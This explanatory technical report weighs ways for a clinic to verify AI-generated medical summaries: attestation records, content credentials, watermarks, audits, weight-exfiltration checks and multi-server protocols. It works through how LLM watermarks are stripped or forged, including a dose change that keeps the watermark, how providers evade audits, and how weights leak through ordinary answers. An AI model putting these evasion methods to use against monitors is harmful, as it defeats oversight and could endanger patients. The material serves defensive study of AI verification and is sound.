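### What a TRACE record binds

TRACE, short for Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence, is an open format for records about AI agents. The company OPAQUE contributed it to the Linux Foundation (2026) in August. AgenTrust's *TRACE v0.1* (2026), the project's page for the draft specification, includes an example record. The record contains the processor type, a data classification, a verifier's verdict, and hashes of the software, the policy the agent had to follow and the transcript of its tool calls. The table compares the example with the six fields the clinic needs.

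| Field | In the TRACE example |
|---|---|
| Request | No |
| Full output | No |
| Model commitment | Yes: the model's name, version and a hash of its weights |
| Time | Yes: the time of issue and a link to a log entry |
| Nonce | No |
| Session | No, only an identity for the agent |

A record with just these fields could accompany any summary the agent wrote, including one that somebody edited later. TRACE is meant to show that an agent ran under a stated policy on stated hardware, and this gap doesn't undermine that. An implementation could add some of the missing fields. The Entity Attestation Token, the standard TRACE uses for its outer format, already defines a place for a nonce.

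The dates in the example also don't match. Its time of issue works out as 23 June 2025, but the linked log entry is dated 23 June 2026. These values are only illustrative, but in a real record, a program that checked only the signature would miss such a mismatch.

cMCP is the reference implementation. It runs as a gateway between an agent and its tools, and it can allow each call, block it or remove part of it. Siddique (2026), in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary*, explains what its signed records currently cover: which tools the agent called, how the policy decided each call, and which policy the gateway had loaded. Siddique, who is OPAQUE's chief platform officer, adds that attestation doesn't prove the policy is the right one. On this description, the gateway doesn't appear to measure the model. If one of its records included a hash of the weights, the clinic would need to ask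 who had calculated it.

Several settings affect what a valid record means. In "advisory" mode, the gateway logs forbidden calls but lets them through. In software mode, which needs no special hardware, the record has only a signature and is as weak as any other receipt from the provider. By default, one record covers a whole session, and the gateway treats an attestation as fresh for 24 hours. A clinic that checked only the attestation's age could accept the morning's record in the afternoon.

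The draft's example includes a link to a transparency log, but in late July Siddique said that adding records to such a log was still in progress. Until that is finished, a verifier can check a record it receives but may not be able to tell whether the provider withheld others.

### Content credentials and Nikon's recall

Content credentials are signed records for pictures and other media, under a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA). A camera or editing program writes a manifest, which can list the device, the time and any edits, and adds a hash of the image data. It signs the manifest and stores it in the image file. If a pixel is changed afterwards, the image no longer matches the hash. Editing software that supports the standard can add a new manifest that refers to the old one, so a viewer can follow the picture's history.

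The signature doesn't stop someone from removing the credentials. A screenshot, or a copy saved by software that ignores the manifest, shows the same picture without them. Viewers can't treat missing credentials as a sign of forgery, because most genuine pictures have no credentials either.

Nikon introduced the credentials on its Z6III camera in August 2025. Within days, a photographer known as Horshack found that the camera could sign a picture it hadn't taken, as Nikon Rumors' *Major vulnerability in Nikon’s C2PA feature on the Z6 III* (2025) reported. The camera can blend a new exposure with an image file already on the memory card, and it signed the result without checking where the older file came from. PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone* (2025) later showed a signed photograph that was an exact digital copy of an AI-generated image.

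In a notice reproduced by Nikon Rumors' *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon confirmed a problem and suspended the service. It then confirmed it would revoke every certificate it had issued, according to Digital Camera World's *Nikon revokes all C2PA image authenticity certificates after major vulnerability exposed*.

The camera signed a false record of part of its input, so the signature protected false information even though nobody had stolen a key or broken the cryptography. The clinic's pipeline could fail in the same way if the provider's software combined an authenticated hospital letter with an unauthenticated one and signed the whole file as coming from the hospital. The software has to check the origin of every part before signing the file.

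Revoking the certificates did not stop the false signatures. PetaPixel reported that a camera with a certificate could go on signing until its owner connected it to Nikon's online service, which would delete the certificate. A forger could therefore keep signing by staying offline. Online validators also continued to accept the pictures. heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* also noted that C2PA's software kit included code to check for revoked certificates, but the standard procedure didn't use it. So a stolen or misused key can remain useful long after its owner has revoked it.

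In May, Canon began offering news organisations a C2PA service that includes trusted timestamps (Canon, 2026). With timestamps, a validator could keep accepting pictures signed before a key was compromised. They wouldn't have helped with Nikon's certificates, because Nikon's service had the flaw from the start.

### Removing a watermark and forging one

A watermark is part of the text, so it survives copying and pasting, which would usually remove a separate record. In one common design, a secret key and the previous token divide the vocabulary into two halves at each step, called green and red. The sampling rule slightly favours green tokens. A detector with the key counts the green tokens and calculates

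z = (g − T/2) / (√T/2)

where g is the number of green tokens and T is the total. An ordinary text of 400 tokens should have about 200 green ones. If the clinic's summary has 260, z is 6, and the odds of reaching that by luck are about one in a billion.

To remove the watermark, an attacker has to rewrite enough text to lower the count. If the detector requires z to be at least 4, the count must fall below 240, so the attacker has to disturb about a third of the 400 positions. Replacing one token disturbs two positions, because it also changes how the next token is classified. By this estimate, about 67 scattered replacements would be enough, which a paraphrasing program could easily make. The text would then no longer appear to be AI-generated.

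Forgery does the opposite and makes a text appear to come from the provider's model when it doesn't. One easy way is to take a genuine summary and change only the dose, for example from 5 mg to 50 mg. This might disturb two positions, which lowers z from 6 to 5.8 at worst. The detector still finds the watermark, although the dose is now dangerously wrong. A watermark that survives ordinary editing will also survive this change.

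An attacker can also imitate the watermark in a new text without learning the key. The attacker collects many of the provider's outputs and counts how often each token follows another. Pairs that occur more often than in similar unmarked text are probably green. Because the clinic's model is public, the attacker can generate that unmarked text. The guesses don't have to be very accurate, since a forged text of 400 tokens needs only 65% green tokens to match the 260 in the genuine summary.

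Designers can make this harder by letting several previous tokens determine the green half. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, one previous token gives 50,000 divisions to learn, while three give 125 trillion. But with three, changing one token disturbs four positions instead of two, so the watermark is easier to remove.

In a design like this, the detector needs the secret key that creates the watermark, so the clinic must either hold a key that would let it forge watermarks or trust the provider's answer. Publicly verifiable watermarks use a digital signature instead. The provider signs a hash of one passage and encodes the signature in the choice of tokens in a later passage. Anyone with the public key can check the signature.

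The signature prevents imitation and changes to the signed passage, but it also makes the watermark easier to remove, because a small edit can invalidate the signature. A common signature is 512 bits long, so at one bit per token it wouldn't fit into a 400-token summary. The signature also doesn't stop anyone from copying a whole marked summary into the wrong patient's chart, or stop the provider, which holds the key, from marking text from a cheaper model. For the clinic, a signed receipt that binds the request and the full output would be more useful than either kind of watermark.

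### Replacing the program that checks

An attacker who can't forge a record may still be able to replace the verifier with a program that accepts every record. The attacker could be an intruder on the clinic's computers or the provider itself. If the clinic checks records on the provider's own website, the "verified" message is only the provider's claim. The clinic should get the verifier from an independent source, check its hash and run it on a machine the provider doesn't control.

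Regular tests with bad records would expose a crude replacement verifier. The clinic could submit a changed dose, an old nonce, a record from another session and a signature made with a revoked key. The verifier should reject them all. The revoked-key test would have exposed the fault in the validators that kept accepting Nikon's revoked certificates. A subtler replacement might reject all the test records but accept anything signed with the attacker's own key, so the clinic also needs the hash check.

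An unaltered verifier can accept records it should reject if the clinic doesn't supply the expected values. cMCP's verification command requires only the record. The approved policy's hash, the maximum age and the list of trusted keys are optional. If the clinic doesn't supply the policy hash, it can't tell an approved policy from one the provider substituted.

Proof checkers have a similar problem. Lean lets programmers write "sorry" in place of a missing proof and add axioms, which are statements it accepts without proof. A forger could add an axiom that every dose in a summary matches the file. To prevent this, Koomullil requires a second check after Lean has accepted a certificate. This check lists everything the proof assumes and rejects the certificate if the list contains "sorry" or any axiom beyond three standard ones and the assumptions the design declares. The program that runs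 both checks has fewer than 100 lines, so an auditor could read all of it before the clinic relied on it.

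## Which verification method fits which attacker?

A clinic that buys summaries from a closed model may have only the text to check, while an AI company that checks its own servers has the weights, prompts and seeds. Their likely attackers also differ. The table compares four deployments.

| Deployment | Likely attacker | What the verifier can hold | Method that fits | What stays uncovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
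| A closed model behind an API | A provider cutting costs | Outputs and sometimes token probabilities | Attestation if the provider offers it, otherwise statistical tests | Small or occasional swaps (statistical tests); a bad choice of weights |
| An open model on a hosting service | A host that cuts costs or makes mistakes | The published weights, through an auditor | Re-running responses chosen at random | Responses that nobody re-runs |
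| A developer's own servers | An intruder stealing the weights | Everything | Re-running traffic on a separate machine | Slow leaks and theft by other routes |
| An open network | Strangers who may work together | The published weights and the machines' deposits | Random checks with penalties, or two independent servers | A dishonest majority, or two servers that collude |

### A customer of a closed model

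If the clinic suspects its provider of swapping a closed model for a cheaper one, it can't hash the weights or repeat the computation. Cai and colleagues (2025) tested what a customer can learn about such a swap from the model's answers. They used open models, so they could generate trustworthy answers for comparison. With a closed model, the clinic would have to collect those answers while it still trusted the provider.

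Crude model swaps are fairly easy to detect. Cai and colleagues cite earlier research in which classifiers told different models apart about 98% of the time, and larger from smaller models in one series about 80% of the time. The same kind of classifier failed on quantised copies. When asked what they were, the models named their family and developer, but asking about their size or precision worked less than 5% of the time. A provider can also put a false identity in the system prompt.

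A more careful test collects many answers to the same prompts from the provider and from the real model, then checks whether the two sets differ more than random divisions of the combined answers do. With a 5% false-alarm rate, this test detected 8-bit copies of three smaller models in fewer than 20% of trials. It did better on two models with 70 billion weights, but a provider could defeat it by sending only 20% of requests to the quantised copy. The detection rate then fell to about 5%, no higher than the false-alarm rate.

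If the provider doesn't disclose its temperature setting, it can blame a low benchmark score on that setting. Token probabilities give a much stronger signal, but the auditor needs the real weights for comparison, and four of the eleven services that Cai and colleagues surveyed in March 2025 returned no probabilities.

They conclude that attestation is the most robust option, even though it depends on the chipmaker. In their test, protected hardware reduced throughput by about 15% for a single request and 3% for 64 simultaneous ones. However, the provider has to agree to offer attestation, and attestation can't show that a closed model's weights are good.

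Image generators leave more evidence in their output. *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026) trains a detector on 100,000 images from an auditor-certified generator and uses 10,000 more to set its threshold. The detector looks for pixel-level traces in small patches and scores each image by its most suspicious patches. A contract fixes the model version and its settings, and any undeclared change counts as a violation.

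At a 1% false-alarm rate, FARE flagged over 99% of images from unrelated generators and 92.6% of images from other versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model. The best rival method flagged 18.3% of the images from those versions. At a 0.1% false-alarm rate, FARE's detection rate fell to 62.4% for single images but was 98.3% when the auditor averaged the scores of five images.

Cheaper versions of the same model were harder to detect. With Stable Diffusion 2.1 and a 1% false-alarm rate, FARE flagged 98.3% of images after 4-bit quantisation but 86.4% after 6-bit. It flagged 80.9% when the provider used 10 steps instead of 20 to refine each image. Yao and Juarez left out 8-bit quantisation because it is a common default that usually preserves quality, which may also make it the swap that tempts a provider most.

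A provider that mixes genuine and substituted outputs would have a harder time evading FARE than the text test. If it took 20% of its images from another Stable Diffusion version, FARE should flag about 19% of all images, compared with 1% for an honest provider. An auditor could detect this difference in a few hundred images.

FARE also resisted attempts to disguise images. On a set of closely related generators, an attacker who knew everything about the detector changed its verdict on 0.67% of flagged images while keeping the alterations hard to see. When the alterations could be visible, the attacker succeeded 77.6% of the time, but a company that sells images can't degrade them freely. The method relies on the provider being honest during certification, and Yao and Juarez haven't tested it on a commercial service.

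### A customer of hosted open weights

With an open model, the clinic can compare hosts with each other and with the developer's own service. The Chinese company Moonshot AI does this for Kimi K2, its family of open-weight models. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* reports "significant differences" between hosts in tool calling, in which a model sends requests to other programs. The November 2025 results cover whether a hosted copy calls tools when it should and whether its calls have the required format.

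*Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes other tests that Moonshot AI has since added. One uses varied images to check how a host prepares visual input. Another uses competition mathematics, because long answers expose cache faults and quantisation damage that short tests miss. The company plans a public leaderboard and gives hosts early access to models so they can fix problems before release.

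A poor score doesn't prove that a host is cheating. vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes an attempt to match Moonshot's own results with vLLM, a popular program for running language models. It advises users to update Kimi K2's chat template, so a host could run the right weights and still score badly because its template is old. Comparing answers word for word would be even less fair. When Cai and colleagues sent 100 questions to several services with random sampling turned off, no answer exactly matched the one from their own copy of the model.

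The clinic should care about an outdated template as much as a cheap copy, since either could spoil a summary. A benchmark can reveal both, but it doesn't check the summary of a particular patient's file. To check that, an auditor has to re-run the request with the published weights and allow for rounding. The Center for Cryptography and Distributed Systems and the company LambdaClass propose a protocol for such audits called CommitLLM, in which the host commits to what it ran and an auditor can later check the weights, the choice of tokens and whether anyone edited the answer.

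### Providers that behave well only under audit

Anyone can download the questions in a public benchmark, so a provider can recognise them and answer with the genuine model while giving other customers the cheap one. Cai and colleagues note that a provider could also detect reworded benchmark questions or watch for repeated prompts. The test that compares sets of answers is easy to notice because it depends on repeating prompts. Anchuri and colleagues mention a related practice called fairwashing, in which a company shows auditors an unbiased model and uses a biased one for the public.

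Audits therefore have to be unpredictable. The surest way is to choose what to audit after the provider has committed to it, as with the random layer checks in *TensorCommitments*. The clinic could require a commitment with every summary, pick 1% of the summaries at random each week, and send those to an auditor. The host has to keep the seed and anything else the auditor needs. If data is missing, the clinic should count the audit as failed, because otherwise a cheating host could avoid detection by deleting the records.

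FARE allows the same approach, since an auditor can test any image a customer has already received. For closed text models without attestation, the clinic can only disguise its tests, for example by sending realistic files from ordinary accounts over several weeks.

### When does cheating stop paying?

Auditing 1% of summaries leaves 99% unchecked, so it protects the clinic only if the possible penalty deters the host. For a provider that wants to save money, cheating doesn't pay when

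a × d × F > s

Here a is the share of responses that the clinic audits, d is the probability that an audit exposes a cheat, F is the penalty for each exposed response, and s is the saving per response.

In a hypothetical example, a cheaper model saves the host 0.2 cents per summary, the auditor re-runs 1% of summaries and recognises 90% of the bad ones it re-runs, and the penalty is $1. The expected penalty is 0.9 cents per summary, so cheating loses money. If the host can spot 95% of audits and behave well during them, the detection rate d drops from 0.9 to 0.045 and the expected penalty drops to 0.045 cents. Cheating is then profitable unless the penalty exceeds $4.44.

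The formula also assumes that honest providers never pay. If a test has a false-alarm rate α, an honest provider faces an expected penalty of a × α × F, and only the difference deters cheating:

a × (d − α) × F > s

When a provider quantises 20% of its answers, the text test that Cai and colleagues studied catches it about 5% of the time (d), which is about how often the test falsely flags an honest provider (α). Because the provider is as likely to be fined for honest answers as for quantised ones, even an enormous fine would give it no reason to be honest.

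Penalties deter only providers who try to avoid them. *SVIP* (2024), which proposes another way to verify hosted models, objects that schemes based on rewards and penalties assume that providers are rational, make no mistakes and don't cooperate with each other.

For an attacker who wants to poison one patient, s is what success is worth to them. If that were $50,000 (another invented figure), the penalty would have to exceed about $5.6 million at the same audit rate. If the attacker were an intruder on the host's server, the host would pay the penalty instead. A penalty also wouldn't help a patient who had already taken the wrong dose. To stop this attacker, the clinic needs to verify every summary before a doctor uses it, and to check the doses against the file in case the attacker changed only the input.

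### A developer checking its own servers

A thief who wants a model's weights doesn't care about saving computation either. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen et al., 2025) considers an intruder who controls one of a developer's servers and smuggles the weights out inside ordinary-looking answers. The developer can't block this traffic because the server has to answer customers.

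The developer can re-run the computation on a separate, isolated server with the same seed and score each token by a method that Karvonen and colleagues also use. Hidden data makes the answers differ from what the model would have chosen. Differences small enough to look like rounding error go undetected, so Rinberg and colleagues calculate how much data a thief could move that way.

For an open model with 30 billion weights, the check cut the information that could leak unnoticed to less than 0.5%. If a model fills one terabyte and its servers send out 1,000 gigabytes a day, stealing it would take more than 200 days instead of about one. The false-alarm rate is below 1% in the paper's abstract but 0.01% in its introduction. A million checks of honest output would produce up to 10,000 false alarms at the first rate and 100 at the second, which could determine whether staff can investigate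 them all. Some alarms would also reveal ordinary software bugs.

The delay helps if the developer finds the intruder or the model loses its value in the meantime. It applies only to a thief who wants to stay hidden. A thief who doesn't mind setting off alarms can go faster. Rinberg and colleagues describe an extreme case in which 10,000 servers each leak a ten-thousandth of the weights before anyone can react. Their method doesn't cover theft from backups or development machines, or a model whose intended behaviour reveals its weights. It also doesn't protect the clinic from a dishonest developer, who would control both servers.

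### An open network of unknown machines

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes a protocol for open networks, where anyone with a suitable graphics processor can earn money by running models for strangers. For each request, a publicly checkable random draw picks the machines that run the model and several others that verify the result. Jobs and checks arrive in the same format, so a machine can't easily run correctly only during checks. Every owner pays a deposit, and a program on a blockchain confiscates it if the machine's results fall outside the tolerance.

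Verifiers can cheat too, because most answers are honest and a verifier that approves everything without checking will usually be right. VeriLLM therefore makes each verifier commit to its calculated internal values before a random draw decides which ones it must reveal. These values show that the verifier did the computation but, like an activation fingerprint, they don't show that the model chose the text unless the verifiers also repeat the choice of tokens.

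Wang and colleagues estimate that verification takes about 1% of the compute needed to generate the answer, because a verifier can process a finished text in one pass. Their formula divides the length of the prompt by the combined length of the prompt and the answer, so it gives 1% only when the prompt is very short compared with the answer. For a 4,096-token patient file and a 400-token summary, it gives 91%. Rinberg and colleagues say that processing text in one pass is typically 3 to 10 times as fast as generating it, which also suggests that each verifier needs well over 1% of the compute used for generation.

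A random committee can have a dishonest majority even if most of the network is honest. If 30 of 100 verifiers are dishonest, this happens to a committee of five about 16% of the time. VeriLLM lets a machine appeal to a second committee if the first rejects its answer. Wang and colleagues argue that one appeal is enough as long as most verifiers are honest, because honest machines can then expect to win and dishonest ones to lose. But the appeal comes from the machine that ran the model, so it helps the clinic less when a dishonest committee accepts a false summary. In that case, the protocol relies on verifiers voting honestly out of self-interest, which a saboteur may not do.

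If 60 of the 100 verifiers are dishonest, they control a committee of five about 69% of the time, and appeals go to a committee drawn from the same pool. Deposits make it expensive to register many machines, but they don't stop a rich attacker.

Refereed delegation needs only one honest machine out of two. The clinic sends the same request to two servers, and if their answers differ, a referee determines which server is wrong. In the version by Anchuri and colleagues, each server commits to its execution trace, in which each entry includes a hash of all the earlier values. The referee asks both servers to open the middle entry. If the entries match, the first disagreement is in the second half of the trace; otherwise, it is in the first half. The referee keeps halving the trace until it finds the first value on which the servers disagree. It then calculates that value from the committed weights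 and accepts the answer from the server that got it right.

The search takes only about 40 rounds, even for a trace of 600 billion values. But the servers' values must match exactly, so two honest servers that round differently could end up in a dispute, and the referee might reject one of them. A model that uses whole-number arithmetic, such as Sable's, would avoid this.

If both servers are dishonest and give the same false answer, the clinic accepts it because there is no dispute. If they give different false answers, the referee may accept one of them because it checks only one step of the computation.

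Neither VeriLLM nor refereed delegation is designed to keep the patient's file secret. Splitting a model among machines so that each sees only internal values doesn't help much. *Hidden No More*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, shows that a machine can reconstruct prompts from those values almost perfectly.

*Private and Verifiable Outsourcing of Open-Weight LLM Inference* (Gupta, Katz and Miers, 2026) addresses both problems with two servers that may cheat but don't collude. Neither server learns anything about the request, and the clinic can verify the result with information that the model's owner publishes alongside the weights. The clinic needs 179 megabytes of storage to use a model with 70 billion weights, compared with 140 gigabytes to run it locally. Gupta and colleagues report that the protocol is 11 to 14 times as fast as SIGMA, an earlier private system that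 didn't verify results.

These guarantees don't cover servers that collude, and the clinic has no technical way to rule that out. It could choose two companies in different countries with no common owner, but in an anonymous network both servers might belong to the same person.

### Two sound methods with a gap between them

Combining methods can cover more attackers, but it can also leave a gap between them. In *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs*, Pal, Zahran and colleagues (2026) found such a gap in their own design, which combines hidden test questions with private inference, in which servers process a prompt they can't read.

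The user inserts three check tokens at random positions in the prompt. The attention mechanism keeps them separate from the patient's file, so they don't affect the summary. The servers return the model's scores for every position, and the user compares the check tokens' scores with correct ones that a trusted party calculated in advance. Since the servers can't read the prompt, they can't identify the check tokens.

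Each method works well for its own purpose. On the distance measure used, honest runs of the same model differed by at most 10.9. An 8-bit copy differed from the original by at least 3,499, and even one more training step produced a difference of at least 471.

But the correct scores show only that the servers ran the right model on the check tokens. The separation that protects the summary also means that these tokens carry no information about how the servers treated the rest of the file. In secure multi-party computation, which splits a private calculation among several servers, the servers can still tell where one token's data ends and the next begins. They could therefore skip a token at random. If the prompt has N ordinary tokens and K check tokens, the skipped token is an ordinary one with probability

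N / (N + K)

With three checks on a file of 4,096 tokens, a server that skipped one token would have a 99.93% chance of escaping detection. If it skipped one token at each of the 400 steps of writing a summary, it would escape detection about three-quarters of the time.

Pal and colleagues point out that skipping one token saves almost nothing, so a provider who wants to cut costs has little reason to do it. A saboteur could still damage the summary this way, but could not choose which dose or allergy to remove. Pal and colleagues advise against relying on this version alone with multi-party computation.

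The repair marks every token in the file. The user picks one of 100 noise patterns and mixes it into the tokens, and a small program later tries to recognise the pattern in the servers' output at each position. Servers that skip a token have at most a 1% chance of guessing its pattern. But the program recognises the right pattern only about 99% of the time. If its errors were independent, a prompt of 128 tokens would produce at least one error about 72% of the time, and the user would reject an honest result. Allowing a few errors would fix that but would also let the servers skip a few tokens.

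The repaired version is about 15 times as fast as zkLLM but still slow. With SIGMA and a 7-billion-weight model, it took 2,260 seconds to generate 100 tokens, so a 400-token summary would take about two and a half hours. If the speed-up that Gupta and colleagues report applied here, their protocol would take roughly 11 to 14 minutes.

Both of Pal and colleagues' versions also require that at least one server does not collude. If all the servers pool their data, they can read the patient's file and then find the check tokens, so the clinic would lose both privacy and verification.
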